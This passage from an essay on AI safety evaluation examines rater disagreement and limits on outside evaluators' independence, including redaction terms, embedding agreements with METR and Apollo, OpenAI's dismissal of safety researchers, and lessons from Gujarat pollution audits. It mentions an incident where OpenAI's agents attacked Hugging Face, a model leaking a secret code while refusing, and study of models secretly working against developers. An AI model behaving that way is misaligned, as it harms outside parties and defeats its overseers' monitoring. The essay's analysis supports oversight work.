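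The 10 percent estimate is generous because, under the researchers' formula, an item could qualify if two of three raters in one group called it unsafe and none of three raters in another did. Under a stricter test, the share fell to about 3 percent. For a chatbot with millions of users, even 3 percent could be a great many answers.

*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern with AI-generated images. The researchers recruited 637 people from 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity to rate 1,000 images, each shown with the prompt that produced it. A Black rater had a 57 percent chance of giving a higher harm score than a White rater, where 50 percent would mean no difference. But among the 450 images chosen to test for bias, South Asian, Latino and Black raters, as separate groups, each flagged 24 to 28 that everyone else would probably have passed.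 Raters trained in safety policy also missed many of the bias problems that the 637 recruits saw. The researchers deliberately picked images that split the trained raters, so the differences would probably be smaller for ordinary images.

### What majority voting hides

Raters may disagree because their values differ, the instructions are vague, or someone misread the task. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, tried to separate these causes using the same 350 conversations. They wrote a program that finds simple rules to predict each rater's labels, such as "unsafe if the user states a falsehood and the chatbot changes the subject". They then compared each rater's rules with rules that predicted safety experts' labels.

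Some raters marked conversations unsafe because of what the user wrote, although their task was to judge the chatbot's reply. Clearer instructions would fix this. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of correcting the user, but raters had no instructions on whether this was acceptable. In one conversation, the user claimed that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot later replied kindly and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Raters in their late twenties to early forties tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. Someone has to choose between these two views, even if they do it by rewriting the instructions.

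Majority voting hides all of these causes. For most demographic groups, Oesterling and colleagues found rules that picked out conversations the group considered unsafe but the overall majority had called safe. However, they describe the data as coming from all 123 raters, so some of the apparent disagreement may come from the 19 whose work Aroyo and colleagues rejected.

One proposal is to add each group's rules to the majority's, so that the developer takes every group's concerns into account. This would protect minorities from harmful answers, but it would also let any group's objection restrict what everyone else can read. The method can't show where a group thinks the majority is too strict, because the added rules can only make a conversation count as unsafe. A teenager looking for frank information about sex might belong to a group that finds the majority too strict.

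### Choosing the jury

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) makes the choice of raters explicit. The operator of a system, such as an online forum, decides how many jury seats to give to people with particular characteristics. A model trained on past ratings predicts how each rater would judge a new comment. The software then fills the seats many times with randomly chosen raters who have those characteristics, and combines their predicted verdicts into one.

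Suppose that 80 percent of one group and 30 percent of another would call a comment harmful. On a jury with two members from the first group and ten from the second, an average of 38 percent would vote "harmful", and the jury would usually let the comment stand. With six from each group, the average would be 55 percent, and the jury would more often remove it. When Gordon and colleagues asked practitioners to choose juries, their choices changed 14 percent of the verdicts.

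Critics can see and challenge the composition of the jury, whereas an ordinary majority vote reflects whoever happened to take the job. But the operator still chooses whose judgements count. The jurors' judgements are also only predictions, and Saakyan and colleagues found that language models couldn't reliably predict how the four cultural groups they studied would judge an item, so the operator should ask real people when a decision matters.

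An evaluator can also avoid forcing a single verdict. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (Reynolds, 2026) proposes a procedure in which raters judge separately whether a model completed its task, followed the policy, created a risk and refused appropriately. The raters don't have to agree. An adjudicator then decides whether each disagreement comes from a labelling mistake, missing information, a badly worded item, or a conflict between the criteria. Items that nobody can settle stay labelled as unresolved.

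In one of Reynolds's tests, a model refused to reveal a secret code but repeated the code while explaining its refusal. A single "pass" or "fail" would record either the refusal or the leak, but not both. So far, though, Reynolds has tried the approach on only 54 outputs, and labelled all of them himself. The procedure also deliberately ignores who the raters are, so it can show that an item is ambiguous, but not that one group of people objects to it and another doesn't.

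### Values that others think are wrong

The discussion so far has treated differences in values as deserving a hearing. The data that Saakyan and colleagues studied included a comment congratulating Uganda on "fighting back against violent homosexuality". Eleven of 15 raters from secular countries that value self-expression called it harmful, compared with only one of five from secular countries that put survival first. These numbers are too small to describe whole cultures, but such disagreements are real. Someone who believes that gay people have equal rights won't accept that the opposing view is just a local preference to weigh against hers.

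A developer can't avoid taking sides. Letting each country's majority decide gives gay users the least protection where they are in most danger, while applying one standard everywhere imposes the developer's values on people who never agreed to them. International human rights law offers some help, since many governments have signed treaties against discrimination and the developer didn't write them. But governments disagree about whether those treaties cover sexuality, so the developer still has to interpret them.

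### People with no seat

No procedure can consult people who haven't been born, and few consult children or foreigners. One solution is to appoint somebody to speak for them. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, who can advise public bodies and review their decisions but can't overrule them. Another is to ask participants to imagine being one of them. In 2015 the Japanese town of Yahaba asked some residents to plan as if they were living in 2060. They were more willing to accept costs in the present than residents who planned from their own point of view.

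A weakness of both methods is that nobody can check whether the representative is right about what absent people would want. Some of their interests are easy to guess, though. People in 2060 will presumably want to be alive and able to change decisions that turned out badly. A representative for them would be most useful for irreversible choices, such as publishing the weights of a dangerous model.

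### Present harms and catastrophe

Some critics of AI stress harms that are already happening, such as discrimination and surveillance, while others stress a possible catastrophe. When thousands of people signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues replied that the letter focused on hypothetical dangers and ignored the people AI was already harming.

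Part of this dispute is factual. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) ran three survey experiments with 10,800 participants to test the claim that talk of catastrophe distracts people from present harms. Reading headlines about catastrophic risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. This is evidence against the claim as it applies to public opinion, but it doesn't show whether governments and charities move money from one problem to the other.

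The remaining disagreement is harder to settle. Someone who puts the chance of human extinction at 0.1 percent can argue that this amounts to eight million expected deaths, more than any present harm from AI. Her critic can reply that nobody can justify choosing 0.1 percent over 0.001 percent, and that a person wrongly refused a loan is entitled to help now. They disagree about the probability and about how much weight to give a speculative risk compared with harm to identifiable people.

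People who disagree about values may still be able to share a testing budget. Suppose an evaluator has ten weeks to test for risks from biological weapons and discrimination, and the first three weeks spent on either subject would find most of the problems. Both sides should then accept three weeks on each, and would have only the other four to argue about.

### When to refuse a compromise

The philosopher Avishai Margalit argues in *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* (2010) that people should usually be willing to compromise, even when this sacrifices some justice. He makes an exception for "rotten" compromises, which establish or maintain a regime of cruelty and humiliation. An evaluator who accepts this view might bargain over how long to delay a release, but would refuse to approve a system that helps a government hunt down a minority, whatever safeguards the company offered in return.

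Splitting the difference can also be unfair in ordinary disputes. If a developer wants a 10 percent limit and opens by asking for 30, meeting in the middle rewards it for exaggerating. Some choices, such as whether to publish a model's weights, have no middle option.

Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson give the main reply in *The Spirit of Compromise* (2012), which is that people who refuse to compromise favour the status quo, even if they hate it. In AI, the status quo is usually that the developer decides. An evaluator who walks out of a negotiation keeps her principles, but the model may be released with fewer safeguards than she could have won. Every side can also describe its preferences as a moral minimum, and if all of them do, nobody can negotiate.

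This reply is convincing for most disputes about how much risk to accept, where a limit of 3 percent doesn't violate anyone's basic principles. It is weaker when the people who would bear the burden of the compromise have no part in negotiating it, since neither side is giving up anything of its own. A legislature could deal with the worst of those cases by adopting a short list of protections that no panel may trade away, before any particular model is in dispute. For the rest, the parties can agree to try a limit for six months and then reconsider it, as long as the developer hasn't already published the weights.

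## Whether evaluators are free to disagree

Expert panels, outside audits and published dissent all depend on evaluators being able to say publicly that a developer is wrong. The developer can often prevent this. It chooses who sees its models and internal data, its contracts may restrict what evaluators publish, and it employs the people who answer their questions. An evaluator who expects to lose access over a harsh verdict may write a milder one, and readers will take that for agreement.

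### Vetoes, redactions and softer wording

Anthropic had a general veto over publication of METR's May 2026 review of the company's claims about automated research. It let METR publish the review, even though METR found that the company's argument didn't support its conclusion. By November, the terms had changed so that Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so.

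That right to disclose has limits. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints part of the November assessment in German, including METR's warning that it could hardly describe some of the redactions without revealing what it had to remove.

METR used a different process for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of several companies at once. The companies shared their most capable internal models and other non-public information with METR. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company approved what METR could disclose before METR wrote the public report.

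Vetoes and softened wording mislead readers in different ways. Suppose that 20 percent of models have a serious problem, that an evaluator always finds it, and that developers veto three-quarters of the critical reviews and none of the favourable ones. If the evaluator is honest, every favourable review that reaches the public is still correct. What changes is the meaning of a missing review. Suppose also that a tenth of the reviews that nobody vetoes never appear for ordinary reasons, such as lack of time. Models with a serious problem and no published review then make up

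0.2 × (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.1) = 15.5 percent

of the total, and models with no serious problem and no published review make up 0.8 × 0.1 = 8 percent. About two-thirds of the models without a published review therefore have a serious problem. But readers can draw that conclusion only if they know that a review was under way.

Now suppose that developers veto no reviews, but the evaluator fears losing access and describes half of the serious problems as minor. Favourable reviews then cover 90 percent of models, and one in nine of those reviews understates a serious problem. A public log of vetoes and redactions wouldn't help, because the evaluator softened the findings herself.

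### The review of the Hugging Face incident

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, have described this kind of pressure in their own work. In August 2026 they published an investigation of the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the software company Hugging Face. According to Reuters, they planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They told OpenAI about gaps in the data, and a more complete set of transcripts arrived only on the last visit. If they had kept to two days, they would have had to publish without it.

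OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They said that they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, and they praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. But they added that, in making some judgement calls about drafting, editing and redacting, they had considered the risk that developers might stop inviting outsiders in after serious incidents.

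METR and Redwood's reasoning is defensible. A developer that regrets one investigation may not allow the next, and the public would then learn even less. But the same reasoning applies to every voluntary review, and it always favours milder wording. METR and Redwood deserve credit for admitting that it influenced them, since most readers would never have guessed. Readers still can't tell, though, whether it changed a few adjectives or the weight given to a central finding.

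### The developers' case for confidentiality

Developers have good reasons to restrict what evaluators publish. McCandlish argues that the details redacted in November could help competitors go faster and so increase the danger, and this argument doesn't depend on whether Anthropic also had commercial motives. Reuters reports that companies also fear that evaluators who have worked inside one laboratory will take its secrets to another. Technology firms routinely forbid their contractors to share such information.

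Evaluators can also be targets of cyberattacks. METR (2026) reported that a sustained attack on it began in early May. The attackers used AI agents to search for weaknesses and tried to trick staff into revealing their credentials. They seemed to want money and may have been looking for access to frontier models. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a way to query a database through its public website. The queries covered only public data by default, but METR found a bug that someone could have exploited.

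METR (2026) described its strict precautions in February. For example, each researcher can view transcripts only from models they have permission to see, and METR's computers can run only programs on an approved list. Even so, every organisation that holds a developer's secrets gives thieves another target.

Many redactions have also been harmless. METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's sabotage report in October 2025 and found the redactions justified on balance. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR examined five redactions and judged that disclosing the material would have done Anthropic some harm with little benefit to the public. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, listed what METR had cut from its public evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5: some long extracts from the model's reasoning, details of a checklist of assurances, and background on an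 interim report. He said none of the cuts affected METR's conclusions or tone. He thought it reasonable for OpenAI to review this kind of document, because METR hadn't intended it as robust formal oversight.

In November 2026, by contrast, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A broad right to redact can therefore be trivial in one report and decisive in the next, and no one can tell from the contract which it will be.

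When Anthropic redacts METR's work, a government institute such as AISI could read the full text and state publicly whether the missing evidence supports the conclusion. METR was able to vouch for the redactions in Anthropic's own sabotage reports because it had read both versions. Anthropic would have to trust a few more people with the material, but it wouldn't have to show it to competitors.

### Negotiating with embedded evaluators

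In September 2026 the companies promised evaluators more freedom. Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, an arrangement known as embedding, and said they should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence". Evaluators set out their own minimum conditions in a public letter that month: independent control of findings, broad access to the companies, and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed the letter, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI.

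The terms discussed in the negotiations that followed were less generous. As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI still wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters. One of them said that the measures under discussion included having company employees observe embedded teams and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Observers might well prevent leaks, but with a colleague taking notes, an engineer is unlikely to tell an evaluator that her managers ignored a warning.

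Both companies objected to this account, though neither denied all of it. Anthropic said the account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. Evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria and conclusions and decide what to publish, but Anthropic reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It would redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Reuters also saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. How much an evaluator can publish under such a contract depends heavily on what the company may call confidential.

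Anthropic then softened its position, according to another of Reuters' sources. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, allow timely publication, and be open about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its terms the next day, which Reuters describes in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

| Anthropic's level of access | What the evaluator can see | Does it need approval to publish? | Can it challenge redactions in public? |
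|---|---|---|---|
| First (SecureBio) | What it needs for a narrow investigation | Yes | Not stated |
| Second | More information | No | Yes |
| Third (METR) | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams see | No | Yes |

Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers and office space. It can't veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents and practices, and can require only narrowly defined redactions. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. For METR, these terms come close to what Amodei promised.

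SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review. A trial period makes sense for access to secrets, because a new evaluator may be careless with them. It makes much less sense for the freedom to publish conclusions, because an evaluator that needs the company's approval and hopes for more access and freedom later has a strong incentive to avoid displeasing it.

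### Secrets that matter for safety

Anthropic also excluded some subjects, including customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture (a model's internal design). Reuters describes these subjects as off limits to METR, but UA.News says Anthropic may remove them from METR's reports. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* supports Reuters' version, reporting that Anthropic told employees not to share architectures with METR because of the high risk of leaks.

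Withholding customer data from evaluators is easy to defend. Withholding a model's architecture is harder to defend, because the architecture affects how well anyone can supervise the model. Current reasoning models write out much of their thinking before they answer, and researchers read this text for signs of misbehaviour. A new architecture might make a model more capable but cause it to write out less of its thinking. An evaluator who can't learn about the architecture can still test the model's behaviour, but may find out too late that one of her main methods no longer works.

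A developer could answer the safety question without revealing the planned model's design. It could tell METR whether the model will still write its reasoning in readable form, since competitors would learn little from a yes or no. It could also let one or two people inspect the evidence on the company's premises.

### Who gets the job

Anthropic chose a company with commercial ties to it as its first embedded evaluator. In September it named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, before Anthropic and Faculty had agreed what Faculty could see or how it would report. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. But Accenture makes money by helping clients use Anthropic's models. In December 2025 Accenture and Anthropic announced a joint business group and a plan to train about 30,000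 Accenture employees to use Claude. Faculty may do entirely honest work, but Accenture has a lot to lose if Faculty publishes something that damages Anthropic, and readers of a favourable report could not rule out that this influenced it.

METR is funded by donations, but it also depends on AI developers. METR's *Featured Research* acknowledges that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens. METR uses these for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so a developer that withdrew them would disrupt more than one review. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

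Anthropic has compared METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replied in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get teams of examiners with rotating staff. He expects six people with employee-level access to spend most of their time keeping up with the volume of documents. Krell works for a company that sells security services, but his point about workload is hard to dispute. A more basic difference is that a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners.

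### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on a company's staff to tell them where to look. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during that investigation. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was that he had warned for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking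 too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked company secrets, which he denied.

OpenAI replied that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that it hadn't dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, it also said that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. The Wall Street Journal reports that OpenAI suspected the three of telling an outside safety researcher about the internal designs of its models. Its security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their messages to that person on the private messaging app Signal to disappear. The company fired all three a week later.

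Both sides' accounts make contact with outsiders part of the case against Korbak. He told the Journal that OpenAI cited a breach of trust because he had dealt with a third party through "unsanctioned channels". The two sides disagree about whether he and his colleagues passed on anything they shouldn't have, and whether OpenAI used the contact as a pretext. Disappearing messages are consistent with both hiding a leak and ordinary caution about privacy. The three say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. OpenAI could settle some of this by giving them one, or by letting an independent lawyer review its evidence.

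The dismissals may discourage other employees even if OpenAI was right. Someone whose job includes talking to evaluators now knows that she can be fired for it, but not what she must avoid saying. A company can reduce this fear by writing down what staff may share. Anthropic has partly done this by encouraging employees to talk to METR as they would to colleagues who work on the same risks, except about the excluded subjects.

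### OpenAI's agreements in November

Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR, but it didn't. Later in October, OpenAI announced that it had run a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood assessed its safety systems, though METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire for a first phase of embedded assessments. The terms appear in thezvi's commentary, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

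Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

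Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way, though Apollo can say that OpenAI refused to confirm something. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, which is reasonable in a technical report. But if an engineer said that her manager had told her to skip a safety check, there might be no document to prove it, and OpenAI would have to confirm its own misconduct. If it refused, Apollo could report the refusal but not what she had said.

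OpenAI also limited what the evaluators will study. METR may set its own priorities in assessing misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error, but OpenAI acknowledges that METR had proposed a broader survey. Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's tests but can't publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. Thezvi takes the refusal as a good sign about Goodfire's motives, though a company that has attracted one such buyer may expect another offer.

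Thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's September promise that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to employee-level access. The four evaluators can't read the company's Slack messages and can speak only to some employees, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Balesni, Korbak and Wang made similar objections. These criticisms are fair, and the limits on scope are probably the most serious, because an evaluator who is free to publish everything she finds about one training run could still miss a broken promise elsewhere in the company.

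### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how an auditor's independence affects the audit comes from environmental audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants that could cause heavy pollution had to submit an audit each year, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system over two years. They randomly assigned 473 plants to either the old system or the new one.

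In the new system, the researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant. They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, so the plant couldn't reward a favorable report. Technical staff revisited some plants, without telling the auditors which ones, and measured the same pollutants again. In the second year, auditors with more accurate readings earned more.

Under the old system, auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit, regardless of a plant's actual emissions. They reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while the independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. Auditors under the new system were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading complied with the limit. The difference persisted when Duflo and colleagues compared reports by the same auditors under both systems, so the new system didn't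 work merely by attracting more honest people.

Plants under the new system also cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because the worst polluters improved. The reduction is modest, but it is the most important result, because more accurate reports are of little use if nobody behaves differently. The regulator could punish serious violations, so plants had a reason to clean up once the reports were accurate.

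Duflo and colleagues tested the changes together, so their main comparison can't show whether random assignment, central payment or the return visits accounted for most of the effect. A government that copied only one of them might see less improvement.

### How much of this applies to AI

AI evaluators have the same basic problem as the Gujarat auditors, because the organisation they judge decides whether they work there again. Many of the Gujarat auditors routinely invented convenient findings, and the experiment is strong evidence that this arrangement can corrupt reports even when the facts are easy to measure. It isn't evidence that METR or any other AI evaluator has lied, and METR has published several unwelcome findings.

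Central payment would help with commercial evaluators such as Faculty, but no developer pays METR, which depends on developers mainly for access. The equivalent protection for a nonprofit is guaranteed access. A developer could agree to admit an evaluator for three years and give up the right to end the arrangement because of what the evaluator publishes.

Random assignment is harder. Gujarat had many auditors who could measure smoke, but only a few organisations can assess a frontier model, and they specialise, so a random draw might send biology experts to investigate a hacking incident. Rotating them all through every company would also spread each company's secrets more widely. An outside body could instead choose a qualified evaluator for each job, after hearing the developer's objections about security or conflicts of interest.

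Return visits would need the biggest changes. A second technician can put a probe in the same chimney, but two competent evaluators may read the same transcripts and honestly reach different verdicts. A second team of evaluators could still check some things objectively, such as whether the first left out a failed test or miscounted its results. On matters of judgement, it would produce another opinion, and the two teams would have to explain why they differ.

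AI evaluators also publish few reports. Duflo and colleagues had readings from hundreds of plants, so they could see that far too many fell just below the limit. Suppose an AI evaluator publishes six reviews a year and softens one of them. If another team rechecks each review with a probability of 20 percent, it has an 80 percent chance of missing the softened one. Rechecks therefore need to cover most of the important AI reviews, which would be expensive but feasible when there are so few.

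Finally, nobody in the US can punish a developer just because METR publishes an unfavourable assessment. More honest reports might still change a company's behaviour through customers, investors or embarrassment, but the reduction in Gujarat's pollution doesn't show that they would.

### The remedies in *Frontier AI Auditing*

Of Brundage and colleagues' proposals, standard contract terms would be the quickest to adopt. Evaluators wouldn't have to spend weeks negotiating the right to publish, and a company couldn't offer that right to an established evaluator and refuse it to a newcomer. The terms would need to define confidential information narrowly, because a company could use a broad definition to block publication almost as easily as with a veto.

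The rule that a developer may correct only an auditor's factual errors would allow Anthropic to point out a wrong date or a misread graph. It would also give an auditor a good reason to refuse a request for a gentler tone. But METR and Redwood, on their own initiative, weighed the risk of deterring developers, and a rule about the developer's conduct can't prevent evaluators from doing that.

A supervisory body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation would give auditors something to worry about besides displeasing their clients. But that threat isn't enough on its own. In Gujarat, the regulator could already revoke environmental auditors' certification, yet false reports were common because hardly anyone checked them and the plants still hired the auditors. An accreditation body for AI would therefore need the staff and access to repeat some of the auditors' work. It should preferably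 also appoint the auditors, since a developer choosing from an accredited list can still pick the most lenient one.

The companies that signed the White House accord could ask a body outside their control to appoint the evaluators, without waiting for a law. They have already promised independent evaluation, and the accord's one-page text doesn't specify how that should work.

### What would show that evaluators are independent

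The most direct evidence that evaluators are free to disagree would be one who publishes a very damaging verdict and keeps access. METR's experience is encouraging so far. It criticised Anthropic's reasoning in May and had much deeper access by August, and OpenAI signed its new agreement with METR less than two weeks after METR published its criticism of Anthropic's August report. But METR agreed both times that the catastrophic risk was low, and its reviews didn't stop Anthropic from releasing a model. The real test will come when an embedded evaluator concludes that a valuable model is too dangerous to sell. Companies were also under intense public pressure to welcome evaluators in autumn 2026, so it matters whether they renew these agreements after that pressure eases.

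Comparing drafts with published evaluations would reveal some of the softening that readers can't see now. An evaluator could give her draft conclusions to a trusted outsider before showing them to the developer. The outsider would then compare them with the published version and report whether the verdict or its emphasis had changed, and whether new evidence explained the change. This wouldn't catch an evaluator who had already censored herself in the first draft, but a second team with the same access might.

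Redaction patterns would also be informative. Suppose a developer redacts the evidence behind 4 of 20 favourable findings and 12 of 20 unfavourable ones. If evidence for both kinds of finding were equally likely to be redacted, a gap at least this large would arise by chance only about 2 percent of the time. The explanation could still be innocent, since the most worrying findings may rest on the most sensitive data, so someone with access to the full text would have to check.

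Evaluators also need to know whether employees feel able to speak to them. An outside organisation could run a confidential survey at each company, asking staff whether they would tell an embedded evaluator about a safety problem and whether they think doing so would harm their careers. The nuclear regulator's surveys show that the answers can be revealing even at an agency with a formal procedure for dissent. An AI company confident in its results could publish them every year. If the share of staff willing to speak up fell sharply after a dismissal, that would suggest they saw the dismissal as a warning.
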